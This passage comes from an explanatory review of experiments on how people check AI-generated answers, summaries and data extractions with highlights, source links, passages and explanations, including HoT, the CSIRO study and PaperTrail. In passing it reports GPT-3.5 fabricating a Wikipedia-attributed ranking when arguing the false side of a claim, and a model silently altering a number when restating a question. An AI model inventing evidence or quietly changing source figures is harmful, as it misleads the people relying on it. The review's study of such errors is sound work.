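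People took an average of 1.98 minutes with links and 2.50 without, a saving of about 20%, but they were no more likely to spot an error with links. They felt slightly more confident with links (4.63 against 4.44 on a five-point scale), and 83% agreed that the links made the task easier.

The study was too small to show that links don't affect how well people detect errors. Sixty people each judged four summaries, for 240 judgments in total, but only about 60 judgments in each condition involved a wrong summary. The study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points.

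Even so, it is a little disappointing that people caught no more errors with links than without, because the test favored links. Every planted error was a wrong field, so anyone who pointed at the wrong number would have seen a label that didn't fit the sentence. None was in the unlinked words, where links might have drawn attention away from the problem. People seem to have used the links to finish sooner rather than to check more thoroughly.

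### Highlighted Chain of Thought

*HoT*, short for Highlighted Chain of Thought (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to ordinary text. A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and the highlights link that reasoning to facts in the question.

The prompt includes eight worked examples. Following their pattern, the model first restates the question and puts numbered tags around the facts needed to answer it. It then writes its answer and tags any phrase that refers to one of those facts with the same number. Software turns each tag into a color.

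One worked example asks how much money a family gets for recycling cans and newspapers. These are the tags for the cans:

| Tag | In the restated question | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every 12 cans | 12 |
| 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 5 | 144 cans | 144 |

The model divides 144 by 12 to get 12 sets of cans, then multiplies by $0.50 to get $6. The software highlights the numbers that the model copied from the question, but not the 12 sets or the $6, which the model calculated. Most of the places where the model could make a mistake are therefore not highlighted.

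The restated question can be wrong too. One passage described 1,003 Korean emigrants, "802 men and 231 women and children", but those numbers add up to 1,033. When Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, restated the passage, it changed 231 to 201, which made the total correct. It then subtracted 201 from 802 and answered 601, but the expected answer was 571. A reader who compares this answer with the restated question will find that everything matches. An interface should link to the original question, because the restated one is itself generated text.

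Across five models from 2024, tagging raised accuracy by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points on most types of task, apparently because the models overlooked fewer facts. Developers might therefore want the tags even if readers don't see the colors.

### The same answers with and without highlights

To test the highlights on people, Nguyen and colleagues took 120 tagged answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic and reading questions. They made a plain version of each answer by removing the tags. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only highlighted or only plain answers. Each student judged whether 10 answers were correct, with at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper.

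| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.48% ± 20.28 | 78.82% ± 28.26 |
| Catch rate on wrong answers | 54.83% ± 30.13 | 72.21% ± 21.99 |

With highlights, students took 24% less time and accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. Because half of the answers were wrong, overall accuracy fell from 75.5% to 69.7%. The paper lists improved user accuracy among its main findings, but accuracy improved only on the correct answers.

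The spreads are very wide, and Nguyen and colleagues don't define them. If they are standard deviations across students, and the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point fall in the catch rate is about 2.6 times its standard error. Chance is then an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The gain of nearly 6 points on correct answers is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

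The time limit may also have distorted the results. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgment of "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower and probably timed out more often, which would have raised their catch rate and lowered their accuracy on correct answers. This can't explain much of the fall, though. If timeouts were equally common on correct and wrong answers, and caused the whole gap on correct answers, they would account for only about 3 of the 17 points on wrong answers.

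The wrong answers that students accepted suggest a better explanation. In one, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Both numbers were in the question or followed from it, and only the multiplication was wrong. In another, a youth club would pay one fifth of the cost of a 420 festival, and the organizer had 90. The model correctly calculated the club's share as 84 but did not subtract it, so it gave a shortfall of 330 instead of 246. The researchers note that the highlights in this second answer were correct.

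A third question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter. The model found two of the three and didn't highlight the one it missed. A student who checked the highlighted facts in any of these answers would have found them all in the question. The links here led to facts that were mostly correct, unlike those in SymGen's study, which led to the errors.

### When most answers are correct

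In practice, far fewer than half of a good model's answers are wrong. With the accuracy formula from the first section, where p is the share of correct answers, highlights break even when:

84.48p + 54.83(1 − p) = 78.82p + 72.21(1 − p)

5.66p = 17.38(1 − p)

p = 17.38 / 23.04 ≈ 0.754

So highlights raise overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. Nguyen and colleagues did a similar calculation for 17 sets of questions and estimated an average gain of 3.3 points. That figure includes gains from highlights making the models more accurate, so it doesn't only measure how well people check. On SpartQA, a set of spatial puzzles that the models often got wrong, they estimated a loss of about 2 points.

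The break-even point is uncertain because it depends on how much highlights help people recognize correct answers, and the measured gain may be due to chance. If it is, highlights lower overall accuracy unless every answer is correct.

Taking the study's averages at face value, suppose that someone has to check 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
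| Time spent | 13.1 hours | 17.3 hours |
| Wrong answers accepted | 23 | 14 |
| Correct answers rejected | 147 | 201 |
| Overall accuracy | 83.0% | 78.5% |

Highlights save more than four hours and raise overall accuracy by 4.5 points, but the checker accepts about nine more wrong answers. Of the accepted answers, 2.7% are wrong with highlights and 1.8% without, compared with 5% if nobody checks.

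Whether the highlights are worth using depends on how serious a missed error would be. Time saved aside, people miss one more error for about every six needless rejections they avoid. That might be well worth it for homework answers, but the highlights would do harm for drug doses, where a missed error can be far worse than six unnecessary second looks.

These figures also assume that people would check as carefully when errors are rare as the students did.

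### Marking doubtful text instead

Nguyen and colleagues propose having a second model rate each highlight. They asked Gemini-3-Flash, a model from Google, whether each tagged fact mattered to the question and whether the tagged phrases in question and answer matched. An interface could then fade the color of highlights with low ratings. On 240 answers, half of them wrong, the ratings came out as follows:

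| Confidence in the highlight | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| High | 73.0% | 79.2% |

Low ratings were more than twice as common in wrong answers, but a low rating is still only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. If 95% of answers are correct, and all answers have about the same number of highlights, roughly nine in ten low ratings will be in correct answers. The tagged answers in one of the paper's other tests had about 12 highlights each. With that many, if low ratings were scattered at random, about half of correct answers would have at least one, and readers would soon learn to ignore them.

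The ratings also don't address the errors that students missed. In the multiplication example, the copied numbers match the question, so a high rating would be correct even though the product is wrong. The missing field goal has no highlight to rate. Strong colors on most of a wrong answer could make it more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues haven't tested the faded highlights on people.

They also show that models can mark the results they calculate. For arithmetic, this seems more promising than fading the existing colors, because it would draw attention to the steps that need checking. It is also untested on people.

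Some evidence suggests that marking doubtful text can work. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a language model to compare products, and some of them saw the model's low-confidence figures highlighted in color. On a comparison that the researchers chose because the model tends to get it wrong, this highlighting more than doubled the accuracy of people's decisions. Adding a second color for high-confidence figures worked too. However, this result is close to a measure of how often people catch errors, and it doesn't show how often such warnings would make people doubt correct figures.

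Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, compared marks for accuracy with links to the source. They showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films, which the researchers had written to be about half wrong, along with a correct passage from Wikipedia. The employees rated several ways of marking the same answer on seven-point scales, including these:

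| Marking | Trust in the AI system | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Every phrase colored, from red for inaccurate to green for accurate | 3.31 | 4.74 |
| Only inaccurate words colored | 3.49 | 4.88 |
| Reference numbers for sentences in the source | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlighted passages in the source | 3.23 | 3.81 |

Reference numbers and source highlights raised trust in the system but made the answer seem harder to check, and some participants found them overwhelming or distracting. The comparison was not entirely fair, since everyone rated these source links at the end, just after seeing designs that marked the errors. The researchers had also assigned the accuracy colors by hand, so the colors were always correct, which can't be guaranteed in a real system.

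Do and colleagues recommend source links to increase trust, and suggest letting users switch them off when ease of checking matters more. But increasing trust seems wrong for an answer that is half wrong, which should make a reader less trusting. The accuracy colors did better, because the 17 people who had at first rated the answer as fairly accurate trusted the system less once the colors revealed the errors.

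The employees only gave ratings, so the study can't show which design would help them catch errors. A later experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), gives a reason to be wary of such ratings. People read chains of thought that contained flaws, and trust tended to be higher where they detected fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.45).

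## Checking extracted data against passages, explanations or whole documents

Scientists reviewing the research on a question often build a table with one row per paper and one column per fact they need, such as the number of patients or the main result. Tools such as Elicit now use a language model to fill in the cells, and law firms use language models to build similar tables from large sets of case documents. In both fields, a person still has to accept or reject each cell.

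*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a 2026 health economics case study, found that AI-assisted extraction got an average of 73% of the data right. About 13% was incorrect, 5% incomplete and 8% missing.

A tool can help people check extracted data by showing them the whole paper, a few passages from it, or a model's explanation of why the answer is right. Passages save time. In *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents*, Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2023) found that people who validated data extracted by software achieved about the same precision as manual work in a fraction of the time. But according to Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), people in that study who worked from excerpts were more likely to miss key information. Irons and colleagues, at CSIRO, Australia's national science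 agency, then compared all three kinds of support in one experiment.

### Three kinds of support for the same answers

Irons and colleagues recruited 162 people online and split them into three groups of 54. Everyone read tables about three news articles on threatened animals. Each table had five answers, so each person judged 15 answers by pressing a tick or a cross.

The model that filled in the tables, a small open model from OpenAI called GPT-OSS-20B, got all 15 answers right. To have errors for people to find, the researchers told it to write "plausible but incorrect answers" as well, and mixed these in so that 30% of the answers people saw were wrong on average. These are some of the answers about the capercaillie, a large grouse, slightly shortened:

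| Field | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the study | Scotland | Alberta, Canada |
| Digital technology used | Camera traps | Drones with thermal cameras |
| Main finding | Feeding predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised chicks per hen by 130% | Feeding predators raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70% |

A button next to each answer opened the support. One group got the full article as a PDF, which they could scroll and search.

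Another group got the three paragraphs of the article that best matched the answer, and could not open the rest. Software chose the paragraphs with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that compares words, not meanings. It gives each paragraph a score by adding up the following for every word w in the query:

IDF(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/L̄))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the paragraph, L is the paragraph's length and L̄ is the average length. IDF(w) is larger for words that occur in fewer paragraphs, so "Cairngorms" counts for more than "study". The settings k and b are usually around 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, in a paragraph of average length, the fraction is 1 if the word occurs once and about 1.4 if it occurs twice, and it stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. A paragraph with several of the query's rare words therefore scores higher than one that repeats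 a single word.

The query consisted of the answer and the name of its field. The wrong answer "Alberta, Canada" matches no place name in the article, so the reader probably gets three paragraphs about something else. A wrong main finding should bring up the paragraphs with the real figures, because it contains words such as "feeding" and "capercaillie". Either way, the reader has a reason to reject the answer. But a correct answer can also bring up poor matches if its wording differs from the article's.

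The last group got an explanation but not the article. The same model wrote the explanation from the article and the answer when told to "justify why this answer is appropriate". For some wrong answers, it explained why the answer was *not* appropriate, and the researchers kept those explanations.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

| | Full PDF | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
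| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Passages and explanations both saved time, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Explanations nearly halved the time, with accuracy about 5 points lower. But the explanation group accepted far more than 70% of the answers when only about 70% were correct, so explanations look less useful than the time and accuracy figures alone suggest.

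Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each group accepted. Let c be the share of correct answers that people accepted, and w the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then:

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c:

acceptance − accuracy = 0.6w − 0.3

w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

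For the explanation group, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6 ≈ 0.60. Putting w back into the first equation gives c, and 1 − c is the false rejection rate:

| Estimate | Full PDF | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These are estimates because 30% is an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If the true share of wrong answers were 27% or 33%, the figures for wrong answers would change by at most 4 points.

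Irons and colleagues plot accuracy on the wrong answers in a chart but don't report the values. Their statistical tests are consistent with estimates from the chart. On wrong answers, the explanation group did 1.18 standard deviations worse than the PDF group and 1.78 worse than the passage group. (The paper mislabels the passage group in the sentence reporting this result.) The difference between the passage and PDF groups is much smaller and could be due to chance.

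The explanation group was nearly perfect on correct answers mainly because it accepted almost everything. Accepting every answer without reading would have scored 70%, only about 11 points less than the group did. The passage group erred the other way, rejecting about one correct answer in six. Needless rejections are usually the better mistake in a dataset that others will rely on, because rechecking the paper takes a few minutes, whereas an accepted error stays in the table.

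If the same rates held for a table with 95% of its cells correct, overall accuracy would be about 95% with explanations, 90% with the PDF and 84% with passages. Accuracy would be highest with explanations even though people using them would accept three times as many errors as people using passages.

Participants did not seem to notice the difference. Their average confidence in their own judgments was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. The explanation group trusted the AI that had filled in the table more (5.4 out of 7, against 4.3 with passages and 4.1 with the PDF). But it didn't rate its explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated their passages or PDFs. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (correlation 0.57). In the PaperTrail study, by contrast, participants' trust fell but their behavior didn't change.

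The experiment probably makes all three kinds of support look better than they would in ordinary work, because Irons and colleagues discarded tables for which people had hardly opened the support, and replaced participants who repeatedly did this. Those exclusions make sense for comparing the kinds of support, but outside an experiment some people will tick the box without opening anything.

### Answers that combine several parts of a document

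Irons and colleagues also split the answers by type. The location and the technology were simple facts. The threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions were lists or summaries, which the researchers call *synthesized* answers.

For simple facts, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For synthesized answers, people were more accurate with the PDF than with explanations, and somewhat more accurate than with passages, though the difference from passages was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). Compared with people who had the PDF, those with explanations accepted more synthesized answers and those with passages accepted fewer.

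A list is harder to check because its evidence may lie in several places, as with the "mostly normal" claim about the physical examination. If an article discusses four threats in four paragraphs, three passages can't cover them all, so a reader may reject a correct list. A wrong list can also be partly right. One wrong answer recommended feeding stations across the Cairngorms estates, which is close to what the article proposed, but added hunting restrictions and a public education campaign.

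The researchers did not plan this comparison and call it exploratory. It still suggests that interfaces should show passages for single facts and make the full document easy to reach for lists and summaries.

### Searching for evidence and giving a verdict

Irons and colleagues explain their results with older research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them, but become worse at noticing errors when it also makes the decision. Showing passages automates only the search for evidence, so readers still have to compare the passages with the answer. An explanation also includes a verdict, which people can accept without thinking about the evidence.

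This account is plausible, but the experiment is a poor test of it because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, whether or not it was correct. Participants were told that "a different AI will check the answer", so they had good reason to take the explanation as an independent opinion rather than a one-sided argument. A model allowed to reject answers would have done better. GPT-OSS-20B had extracted all 15 answers correctly from the same articles, so it could probably have spotted most of the wrong answers if it had been prompted to judge whether each was right.

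In an earlier experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Some people saw only the claims. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, or an explanation in which GPT-3.5 used those passages to judge whether the claim was true.

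People were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% with neither. Explanations took 1.0 minutes per claim and passages 2.5. As in the CSIRO experiment, similar averages hid a large difference, which appears when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict:

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
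|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help, so a verdict can mislead people even when it isn't meant to deceive them. Each group had only 16 people, and GPT-3.5 was wrong on just four or so of each person's 20 claims, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

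GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Explanations and passages lead to the same overall accuracy when the share of right verdicts, r, satisfies:

87r + 35(1 − r) = 79r + 54(1 − r)

8r = 19(1 − r)

r = 19 / 27 ≈ 0.70

A current model would probably be right on far more than 70% of these claims, so people reading its explanations should be more accurate overall than people reading passages, and take less than half the time. The CSIRO experiment could not have shown this advantage, which is a real argument for automated verdicts. But people would still be badly placed to catch the model's remaining errors, and if that is the purpose of human checking, high overall accuracy is little reassurance.

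To avoid giving readers a single verdict, Si and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. This raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims the model had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. A model can invent evidence for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. GPT-3.5 correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but ranked him third when arguing for it and attributed this to Wikipedia, which left a reader without the passages no way to choose between the two.

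### When people can open the evidence

The CSIRO experiment also withheld the article from the explanation group, so even participants who doubted the explanation had nothing else to consult. The 60% might therefore reflect the lack of an alternative rather than a preference for the explanation.

In the last row of the table above, people had both the passages and an explanation that cited them, which is similar to the trace links in the earlier sections. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation alone and 54% for the passages alone. With so few people, both differences could be chance. Checking took 2.7 minutes, so people no longer saved any time. The passages totaled nearly 1,900 words per claim, and people may read that much text less critically when they have a fluent answer in front of them.

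A larger experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), had a more hopeful result. In it, 208 people received eight fact-checking claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two short evidence documents that opened in the same window. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of the certainty score. A control group instead got a sentence restating the verdict and score. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

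| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Evidence documents: share of people who opened them all | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People given explanations opened less of the evidence but did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that quoting the evidence in the explanations helped, because readers could see where an explanation conflicted with the evidence. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes exposed "errors in the AI's logic".

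This suggests that the missing article accounts for part of the 60% in the CSIRO experiment. It doesn't show that automated verdicts are harmless, because every group saw one. Even the people without explanations used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, although the evidence was one click away. To measure any harm from the verdict, a study would have to compare people who see both the evidence and the verdict with people who see only the evidence.

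In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people only whether the claim was true, and several read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI's verdict. The change was reasonable for their purposes, but the earlier behavior suggests that people will work from the evidence when it is short and close at hand.

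### Explanations compared with links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated explanations from sources. They asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them an AI answer to each, half of them wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither. These are the shares of answers that people agreed with:

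| Shown with the answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without help, people agreed with wrong answers more than with correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer, much as highlights did in the HoT study. Links raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it for wrong ones, as a good aid should. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the benefit on wrong answers.

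The three experiments that compared explanations with source material therefore found effects in the same direction, but of very different sizes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 5 points. People already accepted most of those answers, so acceptance had little room to rise.

Links helped even though people opened none of them in 189 of the 308 cases. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may come from the kind of person who opens links. Almost two thirds of those who opened a link still agreed with a wrong answer, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to inaccurate pages might well have done harm.

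Contradictions inside an explanation also helped warn people that an answer was wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. But Si and colleagues also found that when people with only an explanation correctly overruled it, the reason they gave most often was that it contradicted itself.

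This is a weak defense, and it will get weaker as models write more consistent text. It also works only when the model's mistake is visible in the text, and the explanation about Joe Torre was wrong despite being perfectly consistent.

### From the experiments to real data extraction

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with little at stake. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators, who know how papers are organized and care about the result, may be less willing to accept a model's explanation. That seems likely, but experts are also busy, and the physicians in the earlier studies often relied on a summary without opening the record.

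Experiments on real extraction are inconclusive. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a small randomized trial using papers on infectious diseases, participants took an average of 27.5 minutes with a model's help and 34.5 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every extracted item the researchers assessed was correct in both conditions, so the trial could not show whether people would have caught an error.

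Real tables also contain omissions, which Irons and colleagues did not test. They chose only fields that all three articles answered, and no cell was empty or incomplete. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models extracting data for medical reviews were usually right in what they reported but often omitted key information. When a cell is empty, a passage search can match only the name of the field.

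The reverse problem would be that the model supplies a value the paper never reported. If three passages don't mention the value, the checker has reason to suspect it, but needs the whole document to confirm that it's absent.

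## Research answers split into claims and matched to evidence

A cell in a data table usually holds one fact from one paper, but an AI answer that compares several papers may contain a dozen claims, some combining findings that no single paper reports together. PaperTrail, a system by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, splits both the answer and the papers into claims and matches the two sets. The reader can then see which claims in the answer have no match in the papers, and which relevant claims in the papers are missing from the answer.

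### How PaperTrail finds and matches claims

PaperTrail processes the papers before anyone asks a question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the scientific claims in each paragraph. Each claim must be a single checkable statement that makes sense on its own. A program then searches the paper for evidence by comparing embeddings, and keeps every sentence whose cosine similarity to the claim exceeds 0.75, along with the sentences on either side.

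When the user asks a question, the model receives the papers in its prompt and writes an answer of at most 300 words. In a separate call, the model splits that answer into claims and copies the words that express each one so the interface can highlight them.

The last stage matches claims in the answer to claims in the papers. The papers contain hundreds of claims, so the software first narrows them to those relevant to the question, using similarity scores and then having the model select from the results. The model then pairs each answer claim with any equivalent paper claims. A program also compares the evidence in the answer with the evidence from the papers, and flags the answer's evidence as possibly unsupported when the similarity is below 0.55. Because the matching happens after the answer is written, the links can identify support for a claim but not what caused the model to make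 it.

The interface highlights the claims in the answer and lists claims from the papers on cards beside it. Teal cards hold claims that the answer includes, and red cards hold relevant claims that it omits. A bar at the top shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching card, which contains the evidence from the paper.

### Omitted claims and unmatched claims

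As with medical summaries, links that start from the answer can't show what the answer left out. The papers in the PaperTrail study were about missions to Mars. One describes a base for 50 people, another a settlement of 36 people in two villages, and a third compares crews of 4 to 63. If someone asks how large a settlement should be and the answer describes only the first two papers, every citation could be correct, but the reader would have no hint of the third. PaperTrail should list the third paper's claims in red. This works like the deposition prototype by Farzi and colleagues, except that PaperTrail lists only claims needed to answer the question.

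Even a good answer may have low coverage, because most red cards probably reflect sensible omissions. The prompt that selects relevant claims also accepts background information, and a 300-word answer can't include everything relevant from four papers of 11 to 16 pages. The reader still has to work out which omissions matter.

Answer claims without a match are ambiguous too. The model may have invented the claim, or the software may have failed to extract the corresponding claim from the paper or filtered it out as irrelevant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell these cases apart. The software may also mark a correct comparison as unsupported, because it looks for paper claims that make the same assertion. For example, "The third paper considers larger crews than the other two" follows from the papers but isn't stated in any of them. Such comparisons are a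 large part of what people want from these answers.

### How accurate the extraction is

No dataset lists every claim in a scientific text, so Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the claim extraction on 50 passages from each of two imperfect substitutes: SciClaimHunt, where an older language model had written the reference claims, and BioClaimDetect, where people had marked whole sentences as claims. An extracted claim counted as a match if its cosine similarity to a reference claim exceeded 0.9.

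| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BioClaimDetect | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Precision is the share of claims extracted by PaperTrail that match a reference claim, and recall is the share of reference claims that PaperTrail found. The precision figures are probably too low, because PaperTrail often splits a sentence into several claims where the reference has one. The researchers inspected the unmatched claims by hand and found that most were valid.

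Recall matters more for the reader, because a correct statement in the answer can look unsupported if the software misses a claim in a paper. Taken at face value, the figures mean it misses 12% to 38% of claims. It probably misses main findings less often, since most papers repeat them in the abstract, results and conclusion.

These tests cover only the extraction. The researchers chose the 0.55 threshold by trying out five examples. They report no accuracy figures for the relevance filter, the matching or the warnings, so it is unknown how often a red card or a warning was right.

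### The study with NASA researchers

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each completed two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface. In one task, they edited a 300-word AI draft that compared the four Mars papers. In the other, they edited a draft that defended one of the papers against likely criticism from reviewers. The simpler interface already had trace links, which let participants click a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source passage, word for word. The study therefore compares detailed links with ordinary ones, and can't show what happens when people have no links.

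| Average | Ordinary links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Share of the AI draft kept | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail and found the interface harder to use, but they kept about as much of the AI draft as they did without it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call the rise in clicks "marginally significant", but with a p-value of 0.14 it could easily be chance. They conclude that lower trust is not enough to change how people use AI text, which may be true, but the study is weak evidence for it.

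### Did people fail to act on their distrust?

The share of the draft kept comes from the *edit distance*, the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited text:

share kept = 1 − (edit distance / number of words in the longer version)

The program removes common words such as "the", but keeps "not". Suppose this leaves 150 words of a 300-word draft, and that the draft swaps the populations of two Mars settlements, 36 and 50. Someone who corrects both numbers changes two words and scores 1 − 2/150 ≈ 0.99. Someone who leaves the error but rewrites a correct sentence of 15 words scores 0.90. By this measure, the person who fixed the error relied on the AI more.

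If every participant had corrected three more one-word errors with PaperTrail, the average would have fallen by only 0.02. Individual scores varied so much (standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.29) that a study of 26 people could easily have missed a difference of 0.10. Nobody graded the edited texts, so participants may have fixed more or fewer errors with PaperTrail.

PaperTrail also checked a different text from the one people edited. Its links and warnings applied to the chatbot's answers, while the researchers had generated the draft in advance. A participant who saw an unsupported claim in an answer had good reason to trust the model less, but had nothing to correct unless the draft contained the same claim. To check a doubtful point in the draft with PaperTrail, participants had to think of a question that would bring it up or find one in the list of suggested questions.

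Some of the fall in trust may have been irritation with the interface, though Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret it as caution prompted by the evidence. People who found an interface less usable tended to trust the model less, with correlations between usability and trust of 0.74 for ordinary links and 0.73 for PaperTrail. Participants called PaperTrail cluttered, and one complained of being able to read "only a line or two at a time".

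The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study for rushing through without using the interface, typing gibberish or reporting that slow responses had kept them from engaging. They made these decisions without looking at the main results, which is good practice. But someone who ignores the links and submits the draft shows the overreliance that the study was meant to measure. As in the CSIRO experiment, those who remained were probably more willing to check than ordinary users.

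### Explanations for the unchanged editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface took attention away from the writing. Mental workload ratings don't support this, as they were almost identical (4.12 with PaperTrail and 4.10 with ordinary links). PaperTrail's lower usability scores fit the explanation better.

They also suggest that people trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, even though they trusted the model less. Someone who saw no warning might reasonably leave the text alone. The questionnaire covered only the model, so the data can't be used to test this.

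Another possibility is that PaperTrail raised trust for some people and lowered it for others, and that the effects on editing cancelled out. Trust scores varied about as much with one interface as with the other, which doesn't suggest such a split, but the amount of text people kept varied more with PaperTrail, which weakly suggests one. Comparing each person's change in trust with their change in editing would test this better than comparing group averages.

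With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (correlation 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no relationship (0.06). The researchers think the detailed evidence may have made people's reliance depend less on their general trust in the model. However, the two correlations differ by only about two standard errors, and the researchers calculated 66 correlations for each interface.

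More than half of the participants blamed a lack of time. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took an average of 90 seconds to process a new question, though answers to the suggested questions appeared at once. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Lack of time seems the most plausible explanation for why people kept so much of the draft with either interface. To find out whether more time would lead distrustful people to edit more, the researchers would have had to give some participants more time than others.

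### When the task is to revise a claim

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that detailed evidence did change what people wrote. Its interface also splits a cited sentence into claims, and shows excerpts from the cited papers that support or contradict each one. If an excerpt only refers to another study, the reader can expand it to see what that study found.

Fifteen students with experience reading research spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this interface, and ten minutes on another claim with a chatbot that answered questions about the papers and linked to passages. After each task, they rewrote the claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which interface they had used scored the revisions. Those written after using the new interface averaged 4.00 for overall quality and 4.13 for factual correctness,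 compared with 2.87 and 3.07 after using the chatbot.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with PaperTrail. These students had to revise a single claim, using evidence about that claim. They didn't have to wait, because the researchers had prepared everything in advance, partly by hand. A grader also judged what the students wrote, rather than how many words they changed.

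The students also opened a median of 20 excerpts in the original papers. The study tested all the features together, so it can't show whether the contradicting excerpts helped. It also doesn't measure how often students caught wrong claims, because they improved claims instead of accepting or rejecting them. But it shows that people will work through detailed evidence when the task requires it and the evidence is readily available.

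### Kinds of support

PaperTrail and most other systems treat support as a yes-or-no matter, which is why a correct comparison between papers can look like an invention. Sarkar and colleagues propose telling the reader *how* a source supports a statement. They illustrate several kinds of support with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat":

| Kind of support | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | What did the cat sit on? | "The cat sat on the mat" |
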